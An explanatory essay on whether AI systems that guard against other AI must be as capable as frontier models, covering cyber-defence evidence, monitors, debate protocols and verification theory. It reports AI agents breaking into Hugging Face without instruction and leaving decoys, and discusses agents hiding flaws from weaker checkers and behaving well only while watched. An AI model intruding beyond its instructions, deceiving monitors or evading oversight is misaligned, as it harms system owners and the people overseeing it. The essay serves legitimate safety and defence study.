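# Whether AI systems guarding against other AI must sit at the capability frontier

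## What does it mean for one AI system to guard against another?

A guardian AI is an AI system meant to prevent, detect, block or repair harm done by or with other AI systems. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, used such systems in July 2026, when an AI agent system (software in which a language model plans and carries out long chains of actions by itself) broke into part of its servers through a malicious dataset. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a language model that sorted the company's security alerts picked out the signals that revealed the intrusion. Staff then used AI agents to analyze a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions, and reconstructed the attack within hours instead of the usual days. They had first tried frontier models from commercial providers, but the providers' filters blocked the requests because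 the log was full of real attack commands, so they used GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download.

*OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, a news piece from DeepLearning.AI, reported that the intruder was a group of OpenAI's own models. A freely available model had therefore helped to work out what agents from a leading AI company had done. But it had the whole log to work from, and it helped only after the intruder had stolen credentials and spent a weekend moving through Hugging Face's internal systems.

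The parity claim, which is disputed, is that an AI system must be at least as capable as the systems it guards against. If the claim is right, the few who hold the most powerful AI would also control protection against other AI. Otherwise, a hospital, a small state or an inspectorate could defend itself with a cheaper, less capable system. The answer depends largely on what the guardian has to do, whom it faces and what "capable" covers.

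### Five guarding jobs

In *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, sort the defensive uses of AI into hardening systems, detecting and investigating threats, and responding to them. These categories suit computer networks, but guarding against AI more broadly also includes judging a single request or output before it takes effect. Stopping an attack is also different work from cleaning up after one. It helps to separate five jobs, because each may need a different level of capability.

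Removing weaknesses before an attack is the job in which the guardian never meets an opponent. In software, such a weakness is a flaw in the code called a vulnerability, and a working method of using it is called an exploit. In the best-known effort, *Project Glasswing* (2026), the AI company Anthropic gave selected organisations a then unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, to find and fix flaws in important software. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to it. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by June 2026. A guardian in this job can take its time, but any flaw it cannot find stays open to an attacker whose model can find it.

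Nouri (2025), in *To defend against malicious AI*, uses "defensive AI" for models that detect attacks by learning what normal behaviour looks like and flagging departures from it. Banks already use such models to catch fraudulent payments within milliseconds. Nouri proposes similar models for power grids, where they would detect unusual voltage flows before equipment is damaged.

Checking is a narrower task, in which the guardian receives one item, such as an order for DNA or an AI agent's proposed action, and must pass or refuse it. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero partly to build such a checker. His *Introducing LawZero* describes a guardrail that estimates whether an agent's proposed action is likely to cause harm. The filters that stopped Hugging Face's log analysis were also checkers, and they erred on the side of refusal because they could not distinguish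 an investigator from an attacker.

Blocking or containing an attack takes speed and authority, but perhaps not much intelligence. Once Hugging Face revoked a stolen password, no intruder could use it, however capable, though one who had found another way in might still have access. After the attack, the company changed its alarms so that a serious alert reaches a member of staff within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that a slow response over the weekend had done some harm.

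Recovering means working out what the attacker touched, then rebuilding and replacing it. GLM-5.2 did part of this at Hugging Face by helping staff map the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. Recovery is possible only when the harm can be reversed, as with a compromised server but not a pathogen that has begun to spread.

### The frontier, the floor and the lag between them

The capability frontier is the level of the most capable AI systems that exist at a given time, including unreleased ones. Outsiders may therefore not know how advanced it is. For example, Anthropic and its partners had used Mythos Preview for several weeks before the company announced it on 7 April 2026.

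Four models at or near the frontier recur in the evidence from 2026. The earliest is Mythos Preview. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, from the same month, was the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks from start to finish, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. OpenAI compares a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with its successor in *GPT-6 Astra*, which reports that Sol scores 65.7% on a test of operating a computer and Astra 72.6%. GPT-6 Astra appeared on 3 September 2026 and is the first model that OpenAI has placed at its "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Axios (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, explains this threshold as the potential to find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities across well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance.

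All four are closed-weight models. Their developers keep the parameters, or weights (the numbers that training produces), private and give users access only through an interface they control. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. The difference affects safeguards, which are the refusals, filters and access rules a provider uses to prevent misuse. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that a developer who releases the weights can no longer monitor use, ban users or withdraw the model, and that anyone with the weights can often undo the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests.

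Open-weight models mainly set the capability floor, the level of AI capability that almost anyone can obtain. The fifth recurring model, GLM-5.2, is an open-weight model whose weights the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026. AISI found it the most cyber-capable open-weight model at the time of testing. A later Chinese model, Kimi K3, has since passed GLM-5.2 on offensive cyber tasks but still trails the leading American models by a wide margin, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber*.

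"Almost anyone" needs a qualification, because GLM-5.2 is far too large to run on an ordinary computer. Willison (2026), in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*, gives its size as 753 billion parameters and 1.51 terabytes. Renting it is cheap, however. AISI estimates that one long attempt at a simulated network attack costs about $46.

Capability lag is the time between a capability appearing at the frontier and appearing in a given weaker class of models, usually open-weight ones. AISI put the lag at four to seven months for GLM-5.2 and another recent open-weight model, but this estimate covers only cyber skills. A lag can give defenders a head start, a limited period in which they have a capability that attackers do not yet have. Project Glasswing is an attempt to use such a head start.

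### Three kinds of opponent

"Other AI" can mean a tool in human hands, an agent that nobody told to attack, or the arsenal of a rival.

People who misuse AI are limited to the models they can access. In its assessment of the cyber threat up to 2027, the NCSC expects only highly capable states to use AI's full potential in advanced operations, and most other groups to adapt commercial and open-source models. An AI system guarding against ordinary criminals therefore has to handle what they can do with open-source models, plus whatever they can extract from a hosted model by getting round its safeguards.

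An AI agent acting outside its instructions may itself be a frontier system, because developers run their newest systems internally before anyone else has them, sometimes without the safeguards applied to customers' versions. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, belonged to OpenAI. But the developer also owns the machines on which the agent runs, so it can let the guardian see activity that no outside defender would see and stop the agent if necessary.

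A rival state or company with its own AI is not bound by any provider's safeguards, and it can study a particular defence and prepare for it. According to Futurescot, the NCSC named hostile states first among the sources of attack when it set out its plan for a national AI defence. Such rivals vary in how close they are to the frontier, and it is hard to tell from outside. Nouri argues that American export controls have not settled the question, because China's Huawei makes up for weaker chips by linking large numbers of them.

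Defenders do not always know which AI system is attacking them. When Hugging Face published its account of an intrusion on 16 July, it could not tell whether the attack had been driven by a hosted model with its safeguards broken or by an open-weight model. A guardian may have to choose its response before anyone knows how capable the attacker is.

### A model is only part of a guardian

Benchmarks rank models, but a model is only one part of the system that defends a network. The system also includes the model's harness, its computing power, the time it has and its access to the machines it protects. A harness is the set of tools, prompts and checks that direct the model's work and test its output. The Bank of England's *Frontier AI* (2026), which reports discussions among financial firms, states that access to a powerful model does not by itself create an effective defence, and that the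 benefit may depend as much on the harness as on the model.

A British trial illustrates what harnesses do. Teams from nine government organisations spent a month looking for flaws in the state's public code, and UK Government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* reports 407 findings for £13,000 in tokens, the fragments of text that providers count to measure model use. One team passed each body of code through six AI stages, each examining and challenging the previous stage's result, and a person then checked every line. Another team ran conventional scanning tools first and gave their output to the model as leads. The organisers concluded that the choice of model matters less than how people use it, and that many frontier and near-frontier models perform comparably at scanning code. They published no counts for each model, and the conclusion concerns only part of one guarding job, so it is weak evidence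 on its own.

Computing power and time can make up for some lack of ability. AISI plots how far each model gets through "The Last Ones", a simulated break-in of 32 steps, against the number of tokens it has used, up to 100 million per run. As it used more tokens, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model four months older, up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI adds that it cannot tell from the curves alone whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan.

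Defenders and attackers differ most in their access to information about the system. A defender can give its guarding AI the source code, network diagrams and logs, while an intruder has to discover or steal them. The Bank of England reports that a model's effectiveness depends heavily on this kind of context, but that firms hesitate to supply it, partly because of what could happen if someone compromised the harness.

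The defender also needs access to the model. OpenAI limits Astra's strongest cyber functions to a small group of trusted testers. On 6 October 2026, Anthropic opened three tiers of access with reduced blocking, but only to security professionals who qualify. Other defenders are limited to the best system they can run at the time, which may be well below the frontier even when a frontier model is on sale.

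### Three forms of the parity claim

The weak form of the parity claim is that a guardian must be about as capable as the AI it guards against. Bengio takes a similar view of AI systems that check other AI. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* quotes him as saying that the guardrail must be "at least as smart as the AI agent" it monitors. He was speaking about monitoring a particular agent, so his remark does not automatically extend to other tasks, such as finding flaws before criminals do.

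*An AI defense-offense symmetry thesis*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues more generally that to defend indefinitely against an existential threat from misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with human interests), an aligned AI would need "broadly speaking all the capabilities" of the systems it defends against. The post allows that the aligned AI might need them at a higher or a lower level. It also concludes that weak AI cannot defend against strong AI, but this does not follow if a lower level may be enough. The post argues mainly that the aligned AI needs the same kinds of skill, which is a separate requirement from having them to the same degree.

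The strong form requires the guardian to be ahead of the AI it guards against. Anthropic takes a similar position about countries in its Glasswing announcement, where it calls the cyber capabilities of new models one more reason why the United States and its allies "must maintain a decisive lead in AI technology".

The job-by-job form sets no general requirement. Five jobs and three opponents make fifteen pairings, and a guardian might need to match its opponent's capability in only some of them. Finding a subtle flaw before a rival state does may take a frontier model, for example, but blocking a stolen password does not.

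The definition of each form also has to specify what the guardian must be able to do. A bank's fraud detector cannot write a paragraph or a program and is far below any model named above in general ability, but it may be better than all of them at recognising a suspicious payment. Nouri similarly argues for purpose-built systems over general chatbots for defending the grid or screening DNA orders. If such systems work against attackers who use frontier models, guardians in those jobs don't need to match the attackers' models in general capability, though they may still need to match them in the particular skill.

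Opponents of the parity claim tend to argue from cost. The cost ratio is the attacker's cost of mounting an attack divided by the defender's cost of stopping it, so a high ratio favours defence. The offence-defence balance is a broader measure of how far conditions favour attackers or defenders of comparable resources. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, collected arguments that various aspects of cyber operations favour attackers or defenders, and considered how AI might strengthen, weaken or alter each. Neither measure shows whether parity is necessary, because a defender might need a frontier model and still spend less than the attacker, or manage with an old one and spend far more.

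Even when one defensive job requires an AI as capable as the one it guards against, the defence as a whole does not always require it, because doing one job well can partly make up for doing another poorly. If a network's owner can restore it from clean copies in an hour, a mediocre detector may be good enough. There is no such fallback for a pathogen, so the defence depends more on the checks before release.

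## Why might a guardian have to match the systems it guards against?

The case for parity is strongest where nobody could recover from a single failure. *An AI defense-offense symmetry thesis* addresses that situation and argues against the proposal simply not to build dangerous systems. If somebody else may build a misaligned AI that threatens everyone, an aligned AI has to stop it, either by preventing its creation or by keeping it from gathering the resources it would need. According to the thesis, the aligned AI must then be dangerous too, able to do all the damage that the misaligned AI could do with the same starting resources.

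The thesis concerns only defence that lasts indefinitely, so a guardian that holds out for two years does not count as a success. Small risks add up over such a period. A defence with a 1% chance of failing each year has about a 63% chance of failing at least once in a century. The threat must also be existential, which means that defenders cannot learn from the first successful attack. And the guardian must not cripple humanity, so it cannot win by, say, shutting down every data centre for good. The thesis does not cover a bank facing fraudsters or a hospital facing ransomware, because such institutions usually survive a failure.

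The post allows for exceptions even within this scope. The writer leaves open how good the guardian must be at each skill and accepts that it may need extra skills, just as security services must be able to track suspects. Defenders can also sometimes rule out a whole category of attack, for example by proving mathematically that a program lacks certain flaws, which takes quite different skills from hacking. The writer calls the thesis "not well argued for" and possibly too strong.

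The conclusion that weak AI cannot defend against strong AI therefore needs support from specific mechanisms. The four main ones affect different guarding jobs.

### Foreseeing an attack takes the attacker's skills

To remove a weakness in advance, a guardian has to notice it and judge whether an attacker could use it. The symmetry post argues that this takes the same understanding of the domain that an attacker needs. Hackers and security staff both have to know how operating systems and networks work and how flaws arise in them, which is why a criminal hacker who changes sides can be useful to defenders.

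Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, argue that defenders should build AI agents that attack. They say current tools for finding flaws are poor at predicting how an attack will unfold, whereas an agent that breaks into its owner's systems can show which flaws an attacker is likely to exploit. They consider this urgent because AI changes the economics of hacking. Skilled hackers used to be scarce, so attackers either spent months on a few valuable targets or ran generic tools against thousands. An AI agent can adapt its attempts to thousands of targets at almost no extra cost, and the attacker profits even if most attempts fail, so small, badly maintained systems that used to be ignored become worth attacking.

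*Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, a Hoover Institution essay by Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024), makes a similar argument about national defence. Scientists who design vaccines have to work with dangerous pathogens, and sometimes create them, in laboratories with elaborate safeguards. According to the essay, countermeasures against hostile AI will probably also involve advanced AI, and developing them may require help from frontier companies.

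These arguments apply mainly to removing weaknesses, and partly to detection, since knowledge of how attacks unfold helps a guardian spot them. They make a good case that someone on the defending side needs the attacker's skills, but the guardian itself may not. Zhuo and colleagues propose confining offensive agents to audited test networks and distilling what they find into agents that can only defend. If that works, one frontier system could serve many weaker guardians, though they would all depend on whoever runs it.

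### A weaker checker can be fooled

Suppose an AI agent submits a software update containing a flaw that it plans to exploit later. A checker that cannot find the flaw has no reason to refuse the update. Bengio's demand that a guardrail be at least as smart as the agent it monitors makes sense here, because the agent only has to hide the flaw better than the checker can search for it.

Zhuo and colleagues point out that filters look for signs of harm in individual prompts or responses, while an agent can cause harm through a series of steps that each look innocent. For example, it might read a configuration file, copy a database to a backup, then change where backups go. To recognise the theft, the checker has to follow the whole plan, and weaker models may lose track of long plans.

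In *Racing through a minefield*, an essay on how careful developers should deploy powerful AI, Karnofsky (2022) raises the related worry that penalising a model when it is caught behaving dangerously may teach it to behave well only while people can stop it. He calls this the King Lear problem, because it is hard to tell how someone will treat you once they have power over you if you have only seen them without it. A checker that judges an agent by its past behaviour could make the same mistake and trust an agent that will behave dangerously once no one can stop it.

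Deception mostly threatens checking, though it can also mislead a system that detects attacks or reconstructs them afterwards. The Hugging Face intruder left decoys, but GLM-5.2 still helped staff separate them from the real damage. Deception is also less of a threat when the checker does not need to understand what it is checking. A fixed rule against sending data outside the company would stop the theft of the database, whatever the plan behind it.

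### Attacks at machine speed

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of AI risks, warns of "flash attacks", in which an AI takes over a system before human defenders can respond. It predicts that AI will need only minutes for attacks that used to take weeks. A defence that relies on a person to read an alert, investigate it and decide what to do would then be too late.

Less dramatic attacks put defenders under time pressure too. When a company publishes a flaw in its software, attackers race to exploit it before users install the fix. The NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* reports that the time between disclosure and exploitation has shrunk to days, and predicts that AI will reduce it further.

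Defenders also choose to act more slowly. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) compares AI agents built for attack and defence. All of the offensive systems could carry out at least some actions by themselves, compared with 85.7% of the defensive ones. The offensive agents more often chained their actions into a complete attack, while the defensive agents generally kept to low-risk work such as sorting alerts or running predefined fixes. The survey attributes the gap partly to differences in acceptable risk. An attacker loses little when an agent makes a mistake, but a guardian that shuts down a payment system by mistake causes the kind of harm it was meant to prevent.

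Speed matters most for detecting and blocking, and it is the weakest of the four grounds for parity. A guardian that faces fast attacks has to act quickly and without waiting for permission, as the small models that banks use against fraud can. A frontier model that needs a manager's approval would be too slow. A guardian needs high capability only when it has to make a difficult judgement in seconds, such as whether an unusual command in the middle of the night comes from an engineer or an intruder.

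### Covering every opening

An attacker can use any vulnerability that the defender has not found and fixed, while the defender has to look for all of them, as *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) explains. *An AI defense-offense symmetry thesis* describes the attacker's task in logical terms as showing that a vulnerability exists, and the defender's as showing that none does.

How capable the guardian must be depends on whether both sides find the same flaws. Suppose a program has 100 flaws of varying difficulty, and each model finds all the flaws up to its own level and none above it. A guardian as capable as the attacker would find every flaw the attacker could use, while a slightly weaker one would miss a few of them. Under these assumptions, the guardian does have to match the attacker.

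Now suppose that finding a flaw is largely a matter of luck. A guardian with a 90% chance of finding each of 100 flaws will miss ten on average. An attacker whose model has only a 20% chance of finding each flaw will still find at least one that the guardian missed with a probability of 1 − (1 − 0.1 × 0.2)^100, or about 87%. The guardian usually loses even though it is far more capable than the attacker's model, but it can improve its odds by searching again. If the searches are independent and the attacker still searches only once, a second search cuts the attacker's chance to about 18% and a third to about 2%. Real flaws probably fall somewhere between these cases, so a guardian could make up for some, but not all, of a lack of capability by searching more.

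Effort also matters in the formal models in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019), which cover ground invasions and cyberattacks through undiscovered flaws. In both models, growing investment in the conflict favours the attacker when investment is low, because it helps the attacker exploit gaps in the defender's coverage. It favours the defender once investment is high enough. If the models are right, the need to cover every opening handicaps a poorly funded defender much more than a well-funded one.

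This mechanism mainly applies to removing weaknesses. It can reverse in detection, where an intruder may have to avoid every alarm while the defender needs only one to go off.

Existential threats make coverage harder because the openings include kinds of attack nobody has thought of. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* describes a future in which many people have an artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI with the full range of human mental abilities, that can improve itself. Somebody eventually tells theirs to hide, set up its own factories and keep improving until it develops an attack that works. Closing known gaps would not protect against this. A guardian would have to think of the new attack first, which plausibly takes equal capability, or find the factories, which may depend more on access and surveillance.

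### What equal capability would secure

The strategy-stealing assumption often comes up alongside the symmetry thesis, but it concerns a different question. The name comes from game theory. In some symmetrical games, such as noughts and crosses, an extra move can never hurt a player. If the second player had a strategy that always won, the first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy. Both players would then win, which is impossible, so the second player has no such strategy.

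In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019) applies this idea to competition between people and AI. He assumes that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people of similar size has an analogous strategy that would gain them similar influence. Under this assumption, people with aligned AI who held nine-tenths of the world's resources could expect to keep roughly nine-tenths of the influence by doing whatever worked for their rivals. Christiano explained in the comments that he was assuming this for the sake of argument.

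Wei Dai, a commenter, objected that people may not understand a subtle strategy well enough to copy it. Dai also argued that an AI that respects its users' mistakes would do much worse than one that correctly understood their goals and pursued them with superhuman skill, especially if unaligned AIs could exploit those mistakes. Christiano replied at one point that the AI he had in mind would learn from an even smarter one, whose judgement of which resources are useful would reflect everything that unaligned AIs know. He was in effect assuming that the aligned side is at least as capable as the unaligned side.

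A reader argued in the comments under the symmetry post that strategy stealing assumes what the symmetry thesis tries to establish, that the defender has the attacker's capabilities. Given that assumption, the argument is about how well the side with most of the resources can do. That side can always copy its opponent, but it often has a better option. For instance, a state could respond to terrorists by secretly shooting them, but it normally has more effective ways to protect its power.

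The post's writer replied that the thesis concerns an asymmetric game, in which the defender first has time to build defences and the attacker then looks for a way past them. Causing a pandemic that kills everyone and preventing one are different problems, and it takes an argument to show that they require largely the same skills. A defender who could copy the attacker might also have a much easier way to stay safe. According to the thesis, there is no such way, because all the supposedly easier ones require the same kinds of skill.

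The writer summed up the two ideas as bounds on how capable defensive AI must be. Under the symmetry thesis, it must be at least as capable as any misaligned AI, and under strategy stealing, it need not be more capable. The writer added that probably neither is entirely right. The first bound is also stronger than the post's claim, which is that defensive AI needs the same kinds of capability, at an unspecified level. Strategy stealing doesn't support the stronger claim, because it gives no reason to think that a less capable guardian would fail.

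### Staying close to the frontier

Karnofsky argues for near parity on practical grounds. He compares the developers of powerful AI to people racing through a minefield where one mine could kill them all. If the developers who take the risk of misaligned AI seriously stopped, those who don't would probably end up with more powerful systems. The cautious developers therefore have to move fast enough that nobody else's AI can overpower them, but slowly enough to avoid causing a disaster themselves. He finds the situation worrying even if making a system safe takes only about 10% more effort, because so many developers might skip it.

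He wants cautious actors to be able, collectively, to contain incautious ones. Safe AI could help by finding and patching security holes before other systems of similar power exploit them, and by competing with misaligned systems for money and allies. But he also recommends measures that do not obviously require an equally powerful AI, such as agreements to avoid races, tests for dangerous models, and government monitoring of projects that use huge amounts of computing. His argument supports keeping some cautious developers at or near the frontier, but leaves open whether a guardian used by a hospital or an inspectorate has to be there too.

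The NCSC made a comparable judgement about cybersecurity in May 2025, when it wrote that keeping pace with frontier AI would "almost certainly be critical to cyber resilience for the decade to come". "Almost certainly" comes from the fixed probability scale that British intelligence analysts use. The agency also expected a divide between systems that keep up with AI-enabled threats and a large number that are more vulnerable. It saw only a remote chance that everyone would have access to AI for cyber defence by 2027.

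The judgement deserves some weight, since the agency draws on classified intelligence as well as public sources. But "keeping pace" could mean several things. A hospital, for example, might do it by quickly installing fixes for flaws that somebody else's frontier model has found. One forecast in the assessment now looks too cautious, so keeping pace may be harder than the agency thought. The agency considered fully automated, advanced attacks unlikely to develop by 2027 and expected skilled people to remain involved, but in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone directing them.

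### From parity to power

If the parity claim is true, it has consequences for who holds the most powerful AI. The argument has seven steps:

1. To guard against an AI system, a guardian must be at least as capable as that system. (Empirical: this is the parity claim, and it may be true of some guarding jobs and false of others.)
2. The systems that people need to guard against include some at the capability frontier. (Empirical.)
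3. Somebody must therefore run a guardian at the capability frontier. (Conceptual: it follows from steps 1 and 2.)
4. A guardian that can stop frontier systems could also carry out attacks of similar power. (Empirical for real systems, but conceptual if "able to defend" already means "able to do the same damage", as in the symmetry thesis.)
5. Only a few organisations can run frontier systems on their own terms. (Empirical.)
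6. Whoever runs a system on their own terms decides what it does, unless somebody else can overrule them. (Conceptual.)
7. Unless somebody can overrule them, a few organisations therefore control both the strongest protection and the strongest means of attack. (Conceptual: it follows from steps 3 to 6.)

The events of July 2026 support the claim that frontier systems are among the threats. There is also good evidence that guardians can often attack, at least in cybersecurity. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), which proposes giving defenders privileged access to AI, notes that a system able to test a network for weaknesses automatically can help its owner fix them or an intruder exploit them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also warns that developing AI for defence may speed up offensive capabilities. Defensive and offensive abilities overlap less in specialised guardians. A model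 that only recognises suspicious payments cannot steal money, so if such models are good enough, they can protect their owners without giving them a means of attack.

The number of organisations that can run frontier systems may change. Zelikow and colleagues wrote in 2024 that competence in AI was already widespread and that computing power might be the deciding factor. If so, the number depends largely on how many can obtain chips and electricity. Many more organisations can rent a frontier model, but the provider sets the terms, as Hugging Face found when filters blocked its log analysis.

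## When is checking or blocking cheaper than attacking?

The claim that a guardian must be as capable as the AI it guards against is weakest where the guardian can recognise a correct answer that it could never have found. Three-colouring a graph is a standard example. A graph is a set of points, some of them joined by links, and the task is to give each point one of three colours so that no two linked points share a colour. A graph with 1,000 points and 5,000 links has 3^1000 possible colourings, a number with 478 digits. Good programs avoid trying most of them, but nobody knows a method that is fast on every graph. Checking a proposed colouring only requires comparing the colours at the two ends of each link, which takes 5,000 comparisons.

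The work of checking a colouring depends on the size of the graph, not on how hard the colouring was to find. A phone can instantly check a colouring that took a supercomputer a year to find. The gap between checking and finding grows with the graph, because doubling the points and links doubles the number of comparisons but squares the number of possible colourings.

Computer scientists describe this gap with two classes of yes-or-no problems. A computer can solve any problem in the class P in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. For a problem in NP, it can check a certificate for a "yes" answer, such as a colouring, in polynomial time. Most researchers believe that some NP problems lie outside P, but nobody has proved it. Much of the internet's security depends on a gap of this kind. *Asymmetric generation / verification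 costs* (Cook, 2024) gives the example of multiplying two 1,000-digit primes. Recovering the primes from the product is practically impossible, but checking a proposed pair takes a split second.

### Proving that no attack exists

Suppose somebody claims that a graph has no three-colouring. The proof is short if the graph contains four points that are all linked to each other, because those points need four colours. But some graphs that can't be three-coloured contain no such group, and most computer scientists believe that some graphs have no short proof of impossibility.

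In a graph with 1,000 points and 5,000 randomly placed links, any given assignment of three colours has at best about a two-thirds chance of giving the two ends of a link different colours. The expected number of valid colourings is therefore roughly 3^1000 × (2/3)^5000, which is less than 10^−400. Almost none of these graphs can be three-coloured, but proving that a particular one can't be may take an enormous search.

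A defender who has to show that no attack will work is in the same position. Anyone with a copy of a program can confirm that it is insecure by running one working exploit, but even a thousand failed attacks do not prove that it is secure. The AI safety researcher Jan Leike argues in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that people can judge whether a bug is real much more easily once a second model has pointed it out. That makes a weak reviewer far more useful, but the reviewer still can't conclude that the code has no more bugs when the second model stops reporting them.

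John Wentworth, who writes about AI alignment, objects to the general idea that checking is easier than finding. He argues that examples from NP are a biased sample, because NP is by definition the class of problems in which a "yes" is easy to check. As a counterexample, he notes that anyone can write a computer program that stops, but no method can decide for every possible program whether it will stop. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, he traces most of his disagreement with Paul Christiano about AI to how easy checking is. If checking is generally easy, people can delegate difficult work to an AI and judge the results. Otherwise, they may accept work without ever noticing its serious flaws.

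Wentworth is right about arbitrary programs, but a guardian does not always have to accept arbitrary programs. For example, anyone can multiply two large primes, but someone who sees only the product may be unable to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors. If the maker also has to hand over the primes, the check is quick. A guardian can likewise refuse any program or plan that comes without a proof of safety it can check.

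A guardian that demands proof of safety will also refuse harmless things whose makers cannot supply it. Demanding proof also works only on those who need the guardian's permission, such as an AI agent whose actions require approval. An intruder who probes a network from outside submits nothing for approval, though the network's owner can still demand proofs from its software suppliers.

### Questioning a stronger machine

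A weak checker can sometimes test a claim by asking questions, even when the claim has no short certificate. Suppose a powerful computer, the prover, claims that two graphs with numbered points are different, meaning that no renumbering would turn one into the other. The checker, or verifier, secretly picks one graph at random, shuffles its numbers and asks the prover which graph it started from. If the graphs differ, a prover with enough computing power can always answer correctly. If they are the same apart from the numbering, the shuffled graph could have come from either one, so the prover has to guess. The chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is less than one in a million. The verifier only needs to shuffle numbers and keep its choices secret, even if it could not compare the graphs itself.

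Computer scientists call such an exchange an interactive proof. In 1990, Adi Shamir proved that two classes of problems, IP and PSPACE, are the same. IP contains the problems for which an untrusted prover can convince a polynomial-time verifier. PSPACE contains those that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A weak verifier can therefore, in principle, check that a graph has no three-colouring, or who would win a perfectly played game of Go with a limit on the number of moves.

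The theorem requires an exact mathematical claim and random choices that the prover cannot predict, and it allows the verifier a small chance of error. The honest prover may also need far more computation than any existing machine can perform, so many true claims would go unproved.

The theorem still counts against the claim that a guardian must always match the capability of the AI it guards against, because the only powerful machine it requires is the one under suspicion. The theorem's main limitation is that it applies only to exact mathematical claims, and "this plan will not hurt anyone" is not one.

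### Debate with a weak judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes that, for questions requiring human judgement, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person decides which has won. Its mathematical model shows why a weak judge might be enough. Suppose one system, the prover, claims to know how many primes there are up to 2^100. It must also give the count for the lower half of the range, and the judge subtracts this from the total to get the count for the upper half. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong, and the other system, the challenger, picks that half. They repeat this until a single number is left, and the judge tests whether it is prime. The judge does about 100 subtractions and one test instead of examining about 10^30 numbers.

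Irving and colleagues prove that a polynomial-time judge can settle any problem in PSPACE through a debate of polynomial length, assuming both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. They call this result an analogy and do not expect real AI systems to solve every problem in PSPACE. In a small experiment with a judge that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

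Because real debaters have limited computing power, a dishonest debater can break an easy question into sub-questions so hard that its opponent knows there is an error somewhere but cannot find it. This problem is called obfuscated arguments. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest side needs only a polynomial number of steps, even if the dishonest side uses exponentially many. But the debater making the claim has to write out the whole argument in a form that people could judge.

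*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a form of debate that doesn't require the whole argument to be written out. The challenger estimates how likely each part of the argument is to be true, and the prover has to identify an estimate that is wrong. If neither can locate the flaw, the challenger wins. An honest prover therefore needs an argument that small changes in these probabilities would not overturn. The guarantee against a dishonest prover holds on average over many questions, so it allows some errors. Three of the paper's authors later found and corrected a mistake in the main theorem of an early version.

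*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a guarantee for each question. In its example, a claim counts as true if most of 99 published papers are correct and support it, and the prover says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 of them really do, so at least 17 of the 66 are false. A challenger that picks one of the 66 at random has about a one in four chance of finding a false one, and with ten picks the chance is about 95%. If the prover had claimed only 50 papers, a single false one could change the result, and the challenger would have to check them all. The protocol therefore lets the challenger win by showing that an argument depends too much on individual pieces of evidence.

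The papers may rest on further claims, so a debate can continue through several levels. If the chance is one in four at each of five levels, one debate has at least a 1 in 1,024 chance of exposing a false claim, and 5,000 debates would expose it more than 99% of the time. The bottom level could contain 99^5 claims, or about 9.5 billion. Li and colleagues also prove that no other protocol could do substantially better without using more information about how humans reach their judgements.

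The challenger does not need to know where the lie is, because it uses the prover's claims and an agreed rule for combining them to work out how often to pick each paper. That suggests a guardian in the challenger's role could be much less capable than the prover. But the argument must break down robustly enough into smaller claims, and the person at the end must judge the final claim correctly.

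The judge may also need to read very little. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a debate in which a prover writes down the result of every step in a calculation and a challenger points to one faulty step. For a calculation with a billion elementary steps, the judge has to read at most 33 bits, about 30 to locate the step and three to check it. This again assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power.

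None of these theorems helps if a false argument about the final, simple claim persuades the judge. Irving and colleagues base their proposal on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", but accept that only experiments can show where this is true. According to Li and colleagues, experiments with language models provide some evidence that debate helps certain limited judges. That evidence falls well short of showing that debate works against a system trying to deceive them.

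A debater can also win with true arguments and still mislead the judge. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a correct answer usually has several true arguments for it, and a debater can choose those that also influence what the judge believes about something else. In their model, the information the debater conveys about this hidden subject can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, without any single round making it lose the debate. They propose checking for persistent bias across rounds, which limits this strategy but takes the judge more work.

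### Proofs about real software

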